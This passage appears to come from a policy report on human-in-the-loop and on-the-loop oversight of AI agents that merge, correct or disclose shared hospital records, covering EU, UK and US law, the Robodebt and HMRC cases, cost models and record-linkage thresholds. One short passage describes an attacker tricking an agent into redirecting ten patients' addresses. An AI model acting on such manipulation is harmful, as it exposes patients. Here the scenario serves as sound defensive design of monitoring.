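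It must also say who warns whom. A might notify the operator, which would then contact every organisation that had opened the entry. The contact address at each hospital must be one that staff monitor, unlike the one OpenAI used in the Medicare portal incident.

Disputes can delay repairs if A insists that its agent followed the rules and B says the same about its data. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agreement specify how to resolve such claims and what counts as evidence. The hospitals could separate the twins' entries immediately and argue about fault later.

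Who pays for repairs affects which mode A will choose. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 merges a month, 20 of them wrong, and an approver who spends eight minutes on each proposal catches 12 of the 20. Dropping approval would save A about 133 hours a month but let those 12 merges through. If each takes A two hours to repair and the other hospitals 12 hours in total, A spends 24 hours on repairs and still saves 109. The other hospitals spend 144 hours, so the network as a whole loses 35 hours, before counting any supervision or harm to patients. If A had to pay for all the repairs, it would have a reason to keep the approver.

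Making A pay for everything would give B less reason to keep its records accurate. The agreement could let A recover part of the cost when an error in B's record contributed to the merge. The agreement binds only the organisations that signed it, so it can't take away any claim Maria has against A, C or the vendor.

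## When does the law require a person to check first?

Some laws forbid an organisation from acting against a person until someone has checked the case. Others let it act at once, provided the person can have the result reviewed. The first kind gives hospital A a reason to require human approval before its agent acts, while the second lets the agent act by default.

Most of these laws focus more on what happens to people than on changes in records. They may not cover a merge in a shared index, but they are likely to cover an operation cancelled or a benefit stopped because of that merge.

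### The EU's limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody complains.

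The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In each case, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore requires a human either to take part in the decision or to be available afterwards.

The exceptions are harder to use when an automated decision relies on health data. Such a decision is allowed only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suppose A's agent merges the entries of the twins Marie and Maria and then cancels Maria's operation as a duplicate. Marie's consent would not be enough, because the decision also used Maria's data and affected her.

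EU governments want to amend the GDPR, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are lawful. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the Council and the Parliament agree on a new text.

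### When a score counts as the decision

OQ, the woman in the Court's case, failed to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

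The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's credit score is too low. On that basis, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The term "decision" was broad enough to include a score, software alone had produced it, and lenders relied on it so strongly that it significantly affected the applicant.

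The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to explain it but generally couldn't, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Organisations that share records can create the same gap. Suppose the index operator calculates a match, and a benefits office stops a payment whenever the match suggests a double claim. The operator can say that the office makes the decision, and the office can say that it doesn't know how the matching works. After this judgment, the operator can't safely assume that its matching falls outside Article 22 just because an official at the office stops the payment.

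The judgment may not apply to every match. It concerned profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her ability to repay a loan. A match score instead estimates whether two records describe the same person. This difference may not matter, because Article 22 covers automated processing in general, but the Court had no reason to decide the point.

The effect of the match also matters. If a link only shows C's doctor a longer medical history, the doctor still examines the patient and can ask about anything that looks odd. This is much less like the SCHUFA case than a link that leads almost automatically to a refusal.

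### The UK's choice between checking first and reviewing later

The UK kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) brought the new rules into force on 5 February 2026 and kept the old safeguards for decisions taken before that date.

The new Articles 22A to 22D appear in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation responsible must have measures that:

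- give the person information about the decision
- let her make representations about it
- let her obtain human intervention
- let her contest it

Unlike the EU, the UK no longer requires a contract, a specific law or consent for most of these decisions. Suppose a council's agent compares address records and cancels a resident's parking permit because she seems to have moved. An EU council would probably need a law that authorises the automated cancellation, while a UK council could cancel the permit and then offer her a review, as long as it had a lawful basis for using the data.

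The four safeguards do not require the council to keep the permit valid while she contests the decision. She could lose it on Monday, be fined for parking on Wednesday and prove on Friday that she never moved. Ministers can add requirements by regulation, including rules about when an organisation must act on each safeguard.

Hospitals have less freedom than the council. The UK still bars significant decisions from being fully automated if they rely even partly on health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets a test of substantial public interest. A decision that passes the public interest test must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. If A were a British hospital, a good complaints process wouldn't be enough to let its agent cancel operations on the basis of patient files.

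A second restriction applies to organisations that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest" to use personal data. These interests are public-interest purposes that the law approves in advance. An organisation relying on one can't use the data to make a significant decision solely by automated means.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects the person involved to consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result. That person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision and while they can still change it.

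The guidance applies these criteria to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. If A's supervisor examines five of 50 cancellations before they take effect, the other 45 have had no human involvement. A complaints officer who examines a case only after the patient objects doesn't provide that involvement either, though her review may be one of the safeguards the law requires for an automated decision.

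This legal test doesn't depend on whether a person must approve each action or can only override it. Suppose cancellations take effect after a 24-hour hold, and a suitably trained supervisor examines every one during that time. She appears to meet the ICO's criteria even though the cancellations don't need her consent. An approver who clicks without reading doesn't meet them, although Baum and Laux would still place that approver in the loop.

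The ICO found the same problem in employers' use of automated recruitment tools. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence suggested that many decisions were in practice solely automated. Most employers, however, believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand.

In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green and gave the manager their answers. She had been trained to review everyone, but she concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that she had rubber-stamped the red rejections, which made them solely automated decisions.

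The same person using the same screen can therefore make some decisions that count as human and others that don't. A's officer might open both files when the agent reports a 70% match but approve a 99% match without opening either. If the 99% matches led to cancelled operations, A couldn't call those cancellations human decisions by pointing to her careful work on the 70% matches.

Employers also had trouble proving that managers didn't rely too heavily on the scores when applications piled up. Under the draft guidance, organisations should record how the human was involved. For A, a log of when the officer opened each file would be much better evidence than a policy requiring her to open them.

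An organisation also has to work out which of its agent's actions count as decisions. The ICO doesn't count it as a decision when software only applies a simple rule a person has already set, such as rejecting a type of payment card that a shop doesn't accept. A's agent does more than this when it weighs similar names and addresses to judge whether two records belong to the same patient.

The same action can be significant for one person and trivial for another. Cancelling a routine eye test may cause little trouble, but cancelling a cancer scan could delay treatment. Under the draft guidance, an organisation that can't confidently tell whom a decision will seriously affect should apply the safeguards to everyone.

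The law is harder to apply to agents because a series of small steps can add up to a significant decision. In October 2026, the regulator asked organisations for evidence on how they manage agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, and that a person's input at one point may not be meaningful.

Suppose A's officer carefully approves the merge of the twins' entries. The agent then notices two bookings for the same operation and cancels one. The officer examined the match but never considered the cancellation, which harms Maria. A could require a second approval before the cancellation, or show the officer before she approves the merge that it would also cancel an operation.

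Organisations other than the one running the agent may also be responsible. According to Legal 500, the regulator thinks that whoever sets an agent's protocols, permissions and access controls may be helping to decide how personal data are used, and so may take on legal duties for that use. This could apply to an index operator that writes the rules for merges.

The details of the law may change. The regulator is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. The code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Malcolm (2026) says in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that separate guidance on agents is due in spring 2027. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

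### Oversight and the two-person check in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

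None of this requires a person to approve each output. A hospital could comply in on-the-loop mode if its supervisor were able to notice a problem and intervene in time.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database without the active involvement of the people filmed. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

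This rule would not cover A's merges, because names, addresses and dates of birth aren't biometric data. It also would not cover a patient who gives a fingerprint at reception to confirm her identity, because the Act treats that kind of verification separately.

Whether A's agent is high-risk depends on its task. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, such as health care, and those that prioritise emergency patients. Merging duplicate registrations is not on the list, but an agent that used the merged record to decide who qualified for treatment could be covered.

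These duties don't apply yet. The amending law was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a European hospital needs to think about human checks now.

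### Two laws written for records from several bodies

In the United States, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers programmes in which federal agencies compare computerised records to check whether people qualify for federal benefits or to recover money from them. Under the Act as amended in 1990, an agency may not stop, reduce or refuse a payment because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and how to contest it, and waited for the response period to end. That period is 30 days unless the programme has its own deadline.

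If the match concerns income or assets, the agency has to confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to the money, and when. Suppose a match finds a bank account with $20,000 in the name of a woman who receives a means-tested benefit. The account may belong to her elderly mother, and the daughter may be named on it only so that she can pay the bills. The match is accurate, but the agency would be wrong to conclude that the daughter has $20,000 to spend.

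The law lets an agency's data integrity board, an internal body that oversees matching, waive independent verification if the information is limited to the person's identity and the benefits the other agency paid her, and the board has a high degree of confidence that it is accurate. The agency can also act before the response period ends if waiting could threaten public health or safety. Some matching falls outside these rules, including certain matches for statistics, law enforcement and tax.

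Under the American rule, an official who looks at a match and agrees with it has not independently verified it, however attentive she is, because she has only the information that produced the match. A similar rule for A's merges would require the officer to telephone B or check a document that the agent had not used.

The EU's multiple-identity detector deals with links between records more directly. Regulation 2019/817, together with a companion regulation, provides for it as part of a plan to connect the EU's border, visa, migration and police databases. When an authority adds or updates a file, the detector looks for matching biometric data, identity details or travel documents in the other databases. It gives each link a colour:

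| Link | Meaning | Who assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| White | The records belong to one person, with consistent details or a legitimate reason for any difference | The system if the details are the same or similar, otherwise an official |
| Yellow | The details conflict, and nobody has resolved the conflict yet | The system |
| Green | The records belong to different people | An official |
| Red | Someone appears to be using several identities, or another person's identity, without justification | An official |

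A person must examine the yellow links. One might appear when a woman has changed her surname after marrying, because her fingerprints match an older file under another name. Once an official has seen that the name change explains the match, the link should turn white.

Under the regulation, even a red link can't be the sole basis for a legal consequence for the person, so the authority has to act on the underlying facts. The authority must also normally tell the person about the link in writing, with exceptions for reasons such as protecting security.

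A patient index could use this design. A's agent could create a link like the yellow one between the twins' records, but only a person could confirm that the records belonged to one patient. The design would still have a weakness, because the European detector assigns white links automatically when the details agree, and the twins share almost all of theirs. Hospitals would need a stricter rule for when details are similar enough to link records automatically, especially where they have no fingerprints to compare.

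Under the regulation, the Commission decides when the detector starts operating. It had not started by the end of 2025, after repeated delays to the databases it depends on, so there was no operating record of how many yellow links officials could handle or how often they got them wrong.

### When correction falls to the person affected

Two government schemes show what can happen when an agency acts on matched data and expects people to correct its mistakes. Both relied on conventional data matching and rules that people had chosen, not on language-model agents.

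Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Welfare payments depended on fortnightly income. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply payslips or other details, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the period of employment on record, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the average.

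Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in each, including those in which she earned nothing. She would then seem to owe money for benefits she had properly received.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for payroll information. The scheme largely dropped that step and left people to find payslips that might be several years old. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated only from averaged income.

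When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded that money and cancelled outstanding debts, and the settlement added A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission, the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. In 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

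An approver might not have prevented this. If her job was to confirm that the software had divided the annual income correctly, she could have approved every debt without finding an error. To prevent it, she would have needed the fortnightly income, which the tax records didn't contain, and the authority to reject the method.

The British case began in 2025, when the tax authority, HMRC, used Home Office travel records to look for families who had left the country but still received child benefit. It suspended payments to about 23,500 families. Some had gone on holiday, and the records showed their departure but not their return. This was a particular problem in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin. Other families had booked a trip but never taken it.

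HMRC had dropped a check against payroll records, which could have shown that a parent was still working in the UK. Families had to prove they still lived there and received no money in the meantime. HMRC later accepted that thousands of them were still entitled to the benefit. It apologised, restored the payroll check and paid the missing money. It also agreed to let people respond before it suspended their payments.

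That last change moved HMRC from reviewing cases afterwards towards checking them first. Both schemes allowed people to challenge a mistake, but a challenge took time and documents, and some people had neither. The number of successful challenges would therefore be lower than the number of wrong decisions.

### Where a routine approval click falls short

Suppose an official receives a match on her screen, glances at the score and clicks "approve", as she does hundreds of times a week. Her click would satisfy few of these rules:

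| Rule | What the rule requires | Would the click be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision that isn't solely automated, unless an exception applies | Probably not |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Meaningful human involvement, if the organisation wants to avoid the rules on automated decisions | No |
| AI Act, general oversight duty | A high-risk system that people can effectively oversee | It proves little either way |
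| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Separate verification by two competent people | No |
| US matching law | Independent verification, notice and time to respond | No |
| EU multiple-identity detector | An official's assessment of each yellow link | No |

The answer for Article 22 is less certain because the SCHUFA judgment concerned the agency that calculated the score, and the Court did not rule on a bank employee who approves whatever the score suggests. But the Court rejected a narrow reading that would make the protection easy to avoid. The EU's data protection authorities had also said in their 2018 guidance that token human involvement doesn't take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

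Failing the test has different consequences under each law. In the UK, a rubber-stamped decision that uses no health or other sensitive data can still be lawful if the organisation provides the safeguards required for automated decisions. But an organisation that believes its official is making the decisions has little reason to set up those safeguards. The person affected may then get neither a real check beforehand nor a proper way to challenge the result.

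## Which decisions on shared records suit which mode?

Where the law doesn't require a person to check first, hospital A can choose between approval and override by comparing the downsides of each for a given type of action. The better choice depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many errors people catch in each mode, and how much harm remains when they catch one late.

### A cost comparison

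Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the average loss if a wrong action stands, and a the share of wrong actions that an approver stops before they take effect. With approval, the expected loss per action is pL(1 − a).

With override, a supervisor catches a share o of the wrong actions, but only after they have taken effect, so a share ρ of the harm from each caught action remains. The errors she misses add pL(1 − o) to the expected loss and the errors she catches add pLoρ, for a total of pL[1 − o(1 − ρ)].

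Subtracting one loss from the other shows that approval prevents an extra pL[a − o(1 − ρ)] per action. It also has an extra cost per action, K, which covers the approver's time and the delay to correct actions, less whatever A saves on supervision. Approval is cheaper overall when:

pL[a − o(1 − ρ)] > K

As an illustration, suppose p = 2%, L = $5,000, a = 0.6, o = 0.7 and K = $4, which would pay for eight minutes of an officer's time at $30 an hour. The expected loss per action if nobody checks it is then pL = $100.

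| Action | Expected loss with approval | Expected loss with override | Gain from approval before K | Gain after K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (ρ = 0.95) | $40.00 | $96.50 | $56.50 | $52.50 |
| Address correction (ρ = 0.05) | $40.00 | $33.50 | −$6.50 | −$10.50 |
| Disclosure with a weak approver (ρ = 0.95, a = 0.05) | $95.00 | $96.50 | $1.50 | −$2.50 |

Approval is much better for the disclosure because a supervisor can repair almost none of the harm afterwards. Override would be better for the address correction even if approval took no time or effort. With these detection rates, approval becomes the better choice once more than 20% of the harm would remain after repair.

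A wrong address usually costs far less than $5,000, but a smaller L would not make approval the better choice, because L doesn't affect the sign of the expression in brackets. Approval would be cheaper at these values if the supervisor caught fewer than about 59% of wrong corrections.

The weak approver is realistic because testers in Anthropic's coding experiment refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. Override looks $2.50 cheaper here but still leaves $96.50 of the original $100 loss. Neither mode protects patients well, so A needs to limit what the agent can disclose or add another kind of check.

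Reid and colleagues describe one such limit. The agent works only with placeholders, such as a tag that stands for a date of birth. Just before sending, separate software inserts the real values, but only for fields the recipient is allowed to receive. The agent could still pick the wrong patient, but it couldn't send psychiatric notes to a clinic that may see only allergies. A could also block any disclosure to a hospital where the patient has no appointment. If that rule stopped 80% of the wrong disclosures, the expected loss would fall from $100 to $20 before any human review.

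### What the comparison leaves out

An approver also refuses some correct actions. If she refused 5% of them and each refusal cost $100 in missing information, that would add $4.90 per action to the cost of approval, which is more than K. A supervisor can reverse correct actions too, so A should count these mistakes in both modes.

L is an average, and the harm may fall very unevenly. An average loss of $5,000 could mean that 99 patients lose nothing and one suffers harm equivalent to $500,000, perhaps because her new address reached a violent former partner. A should give patients like her stricter protection even if override is better on average.

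Rare disasters are hard to include in the expected loss. If one action in 10 million wiped out an index worth $50 million, that risk would add $5 to the expected loss per action. But A could never measure a probability that small from its own records, and A might not survive the loss. A hard limit on how many records the agent can change at once makes more sense than putting a price on this risk.

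The comparison also treats the modes as alternatives, though A could use both. Suppose an approver checks each address correction and a supervisor monitors the approved ones. If the supervisor still catches 70% of the errors the approver misses, the expected loss falls from $33.50 with override alone to $13.40. Adding approval would then be worth up to $20.10 per action.

This gain depends on the two people catching different errors. If the supervisor would have caught every error that the approver stops, she catches only a quarter of the remaining errors. Adding approval then saves $3, less than it costs.

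### How much to leave unreviewed

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a different model, which asks what share of an agent's actions should go ahead without review. Call that share s, the cost of one review c, and the expected harm from one unreviewed action h. The model adds a factor β for the way errors spread when one unreviewed action builds on another. The cost per action is then:

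c(1 − s) + hs(1 + βs)

When β is positive, cost is lowest at s = (c − h)/(2βh), if that lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1.5, A would leave 78% of actions unreviewed if harm is 30% of the review cost, but only 8% if harm is 80% of the review cost. If the harm is at least as large as the review cost, A should review everything.

According to the book, nobody has estimated these values for a real agent. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error, because it counts no harm from reviewed actions. If an approver catches 5% of errors, using the model would lead to expensive reviews that prevent almost no harm. The model also assumes a single organisation, but in a network the hospital that saves on review may not be the one that suffers the harm.

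The book's treatment of limits is more useful for shared records. It treats legal duties as fixed, so some actions need a person whatever the cost comparison shows. It also accounts for the number of reviews that staff can complete. If A's officer can review only 60 cases a day, she should spend her time on the actions where each minute of review prevents the most harm. A therefore needs a separate rule for each type of action.

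### Sending only doubtful matches to a person

A can also vary the mode within one type of action. Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) allows three decisions about a pair of records: link them, don't link them, or call them a possible link if the evidence can't support either decision at the chosen error rates. A program scores each pair, links those above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to a person. According to LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*, Fellegi and Sunter showed that this rule sends the fewest pairs to a person for any given limits on false matches and missed matches.

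The score is the sum of a weight for each field. Let m be the chance that a field agrees when the records describe the same person, and u the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. If the field agrees, its weight is log₂(m/u). If it disagrees, its weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)).

With invented values for m and u, one pair might score as follows:

| Field | m | u | Result | Weight |
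|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | Agrees | 6.57 |
| Day and month of birth | 0.97 | 0.003 | Agrees | 8.34 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.02 | Disagrees | −2.29 |
| Total | | | | 12.62 |

If the thresholds are 10 and 15 (also illustrative), this pair goes to A's officer. The different postcode counts only slightly against a match because people move house.

A score of 12.62 means this evidence is 2^12.62, or about 6,300, times as likely if the records describe one person as if they describe two. But most pairs the program compares belong to different people. If only one pair in 1,000 is a true match, the odds start at 999 to 1 against and end at about 6.3 to 1 in favour. The chance of a true match is then 86%, so a merge would be wrong 14% of the time.

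This 14% can serve as p in the cost comparison, so the case for approval is much stronger for this pair than for a pair at the upper threshold, where p would be 3%. Resnick (2017) recommends higher thresholds when false matches matter most and lower thresholds when missed matches matter most, but leaves the exact values to human judgement.

The rule fails for the twins, Marie and Maria. It treats each field as independent evidence, but they share a surname, a birthday and a home because they are twins. Agreement on all three fields gives them a score of 20.23. If the program also compared first names, with m = 0.9 and u = 0.01, their different names would lower the score only to 16.92. The program would still link them automatically, so the approver would never see the pair.

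Comparing spellings makes this worse. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) notes that a common similarity measure gives "Robert" and "Roberta" a score of 0.97 out of 1, but "Robert" and "Bob" only 0.50. On the same measure, "Marie" and "Maria" score 0.92.

A could have a person review every pair with different first names but the same address, whatever its score. It should also check a random sample of high-scoring pairs, since it can't predict every kind of misleading agreement. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) suggests this combination for operational reviews, with many samples near the thresholds and a few elsewhere for monitoring.

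### How well people and language models judge the doubtful matches

Automatic linking can greatly reduce clerical work. *Record Linkage*, a set of lecture slides from Eustat, the Basque statistics office, compares a fully clerical matching operation with a computer-assisted one in 1990. The clerical operation took 3,000 clerks six months and had a 5% false-match rate. In 1990 a computer made 75% of the matches, 200 clerks worked for six weeks, and the false-match rate was 0.2%. The operations may have differed in size and difficulty, so the software may not account for the whole improvement.

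Reviewers of the remaining cases don't always agree. In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, a study in Laos, three reviewers examined 5,740 records flagged as potential matches. They accepted 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240, and the final consensus was to accept 3,191. The first reviewer accepted at least 218 records that were left out of the final consensus. At A, whether a merge went ahead could depend on which reviewer was on duty.

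*Data mining technique for identifying mortality patterns in a pulmonary tuberculosis cohort* shows one way to handle such doubt. The researchers went through pairs from the highest score downwards until they reached some they couldn't classify confidently. They then reviewed every pair below that point and treated any that remained doubtful as non-matches. A could use the same default for merges, though this would leave some true matches unlinked.

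Language models could take over some of this review. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* describes fuzzylink, a software package that uses a language model to label example pairs and then trains a classifier on those labels. The model might identify Bob as short for Robert, which a spelling measure would miss. But if it mislabelled twins' records, the classifier could learn that mistake and repeat it across the index.

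*Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare* compared the decisions of the language model GPT-4o with those of a medical expert. Each decided whether to accept 1,401 pairs of disease descriptions proposed by software. They agreed on 1,285 pairs, or 92%. The model accepted 98 pairs that the expert rejected, and rejected 18 that the expert accepted.

Of those 98 pairs, 27 described different diseases. In another 57, the proposed description was valid but too narrow, although the model had been instructed to reject narrower descriptions. A model that tends to accept pairs would be poor at preventing false merges.

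The 92% agreement rate is also a poor measure of how many errors the model catches. If the expert rejected 400 pairs in total, the model caught 302 of them, or about 76%. If the expert rejected 150, it caught only 52, or 35%. The agreement rate would be the same in both cases. A would need to test the model on known false merges of patient records, especially those of twins and of parents and children with the same name, before using it in place of its officer.

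### What published guidance recommends

Three recent schemes sort an agent's actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can reverse them:

| Scheme | No person involved | A person can watch or intervene | A person must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable | Live monitoring and batch review | Checkpoints based on risk, reversibility and sensitivity |
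| Reid and colleagues | Low-risk, reversible actions | A cooling-off period before a transaction becomes final | High-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence actions |
| AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* | Low-risk, reversible actions | Medium-risk actions, which go ahead while an operator is aware of them | High-risk or irreversible actions |

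They all support approval for disclosing a psychiatric file and automatic handling of a misspelt street name. They are less helpful for actions that are irreversible but unlikely to matter. When A's agent reads a patient's postcode in B's record, nobody can undo the read. But if 1% of such reads are wrong and each wrong read costs $50, the expected loss per read is 50 cents, so a $4 approval would not be worthwhile even if the approver caught every error.

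If "external" in Reid and colleagues' list is read literally, almost every action would need approval again, because most actions on shared records affect another organisation. It makes more sense to require approval when A cannot reverse an action's consequences by itself and they are large enough to justify the burden of approval.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives the most specific engineering advice, although the steps rely on its own products. It recommends enforcing the categories in software before the agent can act, filtering out obvious violations before they reach a reviewer, and setting timeouts after which a request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For shared records, the hospitals still have to decide which defaults are safe. Leaving two records separate may be safe when nobody has approved a routine merge, but withholding an allergy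 during an emergency is not.

AWS's middle category is also weaker than on-the-loop mode, because an operator can be aware of an action without being able to stop or reverse it. A would have to give her that power.

The Singapore Consensus is the most flexible of the three and lets deployers choose a combination of methods. When agents work across organisations, it makes whoever runs the layer that coordinates them responsible for coherent oversight. A, B and C may have no such layer. Their index operator can control merges but doesn't see a file that A's agent sends directly to C.

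### A default mode for each kind of action

The following defaults assume that the law allows the action and that A's reviewers have passed tests with seeded errors:

| Action | Default mode | Reason | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | On the loop, with limits on the number and type of records | Approving each routine read costs more than it prevents | Require approval for especially sensitive notes and bulk reads |
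| Disclose | In the loop | Nobody can make a recipient forget what she has read | Routine transfers of fixed fields to a recipient the record holder has already approved; urgent care |
| Correct | On the loop, with the old value saved | A supervisor can usually restore the old value | Require approval for changes to allergies, blood groups or details used to identify a patient |
| Link or merge | In the loop for doubtful pairs; on the loop for strong matches | The chance of error varies widely from pair to pair | Always require approval before combining the files themselves, and for possible twins |
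| Delete | In the loop | The record may be gone for good, or other organisations may miss its absence | On the loop if the record is only hidden and staff can restore it promptly |
| Decide on a benefit or treatment | In the loop, with access to evidence beyond the match | A person may lose income or care before she can object | On the loop for restoring a payment that was stopped by mistake |

A hold period can help with the on-the-loop cases if the delay does less harm than the errors it prevents. Urgent exceptions should still leave a record for someone to check afterwards.

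These defaults depend on what an action does, whatever the software calls it. Linking records needs approval as a disclosure if it opens a file to other practices, even if the match is nearly certain. Correcting an address can also become a disclosure if the system automatically sends test results there.

The mode also depends on whose record the agent changes. Organisation A can let its agent correct street names in its own files while its staff supervise. If the agent would make the same correction to organisation B's record, B should decide whether B's staff must approve it.

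### Small actions that add up

Suppose A's agent reads 500 of B's records a day. Each read has a legitimate purpose, and none is worth an approver's time. If B has 15,000 patients, A could have copied B's whole patient register within 30 days. B might not have agreed to that if A had asked for it all at once.

The cost comparison considers each action separately, so it misses this accumulation. The factor β in the model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is meant to account for it, but nobody knows what value β should have for patient records. It is more practical to limit the total and require approval when the agent reaches the limit. There needs to be a monthly limit as well as a daily one, because an agent limited to 100 reads a day could still collect 3,000 records a month.

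Links can also accumulate, joining more than two records. In the Laos study, 194 of the 1,484 groups of matching records contained three to five records. Four links can join five records, but they imply that all ten possible pairs match. An officer might approve each link because the two records look alike, without comparing the first record with the last. When a new link would enlarge a group, she should see the whole group.

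Sometimes no single organisation can see a harmful pattern. Suppose an attacker tricks an agent into changing one patient's address at each of ten hospitals to the same house. Each hospital sees one ordinary, reversible correction, but post for all ten patients starts going to a stranger. Reid and colleagues recommend shared monitoring that combines data from all participants to detect such patterns.

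The monitoring has to track the organisation and purpose behind the actions, because an agent can split one large request into many small ones or pass part of the work to another agent. It also creates a privacy risk, because a central log of every patient and every hospital that looked her up would be very sensitive. The operator could reduce that risk by keeping only counts where they are enough, but it would need to compare the addresses themselves to detect the ten changes.

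### When hospitals rank the same risk differently

Suppose B is a psychiatric hospital and C runs an emergency department. B worries most about a stranger reading its notes, and C about a doctor treating a patient without them. Both concerns are reasonable, but they can lead B and C to favour different modes for the same disclosure.

With the earlier detection rates, approval prevented $56.50 of loss per disclosure when a wrong disclosure cost $5,000. If B puts that cost at $50,000, approval prevents $565 per disclosure. C might accept the $5,000 estimate but think waiting for approval costs an average of $100 per correct disclosure. That delay adds $98 per action to K, so C would prefer override.

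Averaging the two estimates would hide that different patients suffer the two kinds of harm. Letting the strictest hospital decide would protect B's patients, but it could harm C's. It would also give each hospital a reason to call everything high-risk, as long as other hospitals had to deal with the delays.

A better starting point is to let the record holder set the minimum protection for its own records, since it answers for their disclosure. If organisation A's agent acted on organisation B's records, A could add stricter rules for its agent but couldn't relax B's. If B required approval, it would also have to provide an approver and respond within an agreed time, so that it shared the burden of its caution.

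The hospitals can often reduce the conflict by setting different rules for different parts of the record. B could release allergies and current medicines without individual approval but require it for therapy notes. In an emergency, C's doctor could give a reason and open the notes without waiting for approval, and B could review the access the next day. That review couldn't undo an improper disclosure, but it could detect and discourage misuse.

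The agreement should name actions and fields instead of using labels such as "medium risk", which B and C may interpret differently. It should also let patients ask for stronger protection, because neither hospital can tell from a file alone that a patient would be in danger if certain people learned their address.

### When to change an action's mode

A low error rate is a reason to consider moving an action from approval to override, but A needs enough cases to measure that rate. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* compared ways of matching patients between two health systems in Los Angeles, UCLA and Cedars-Sinai. The researchers manually checked samples of 200 patients. They chose that size because the 95% interval for an error rate of 3% would run from 1% to 6%.

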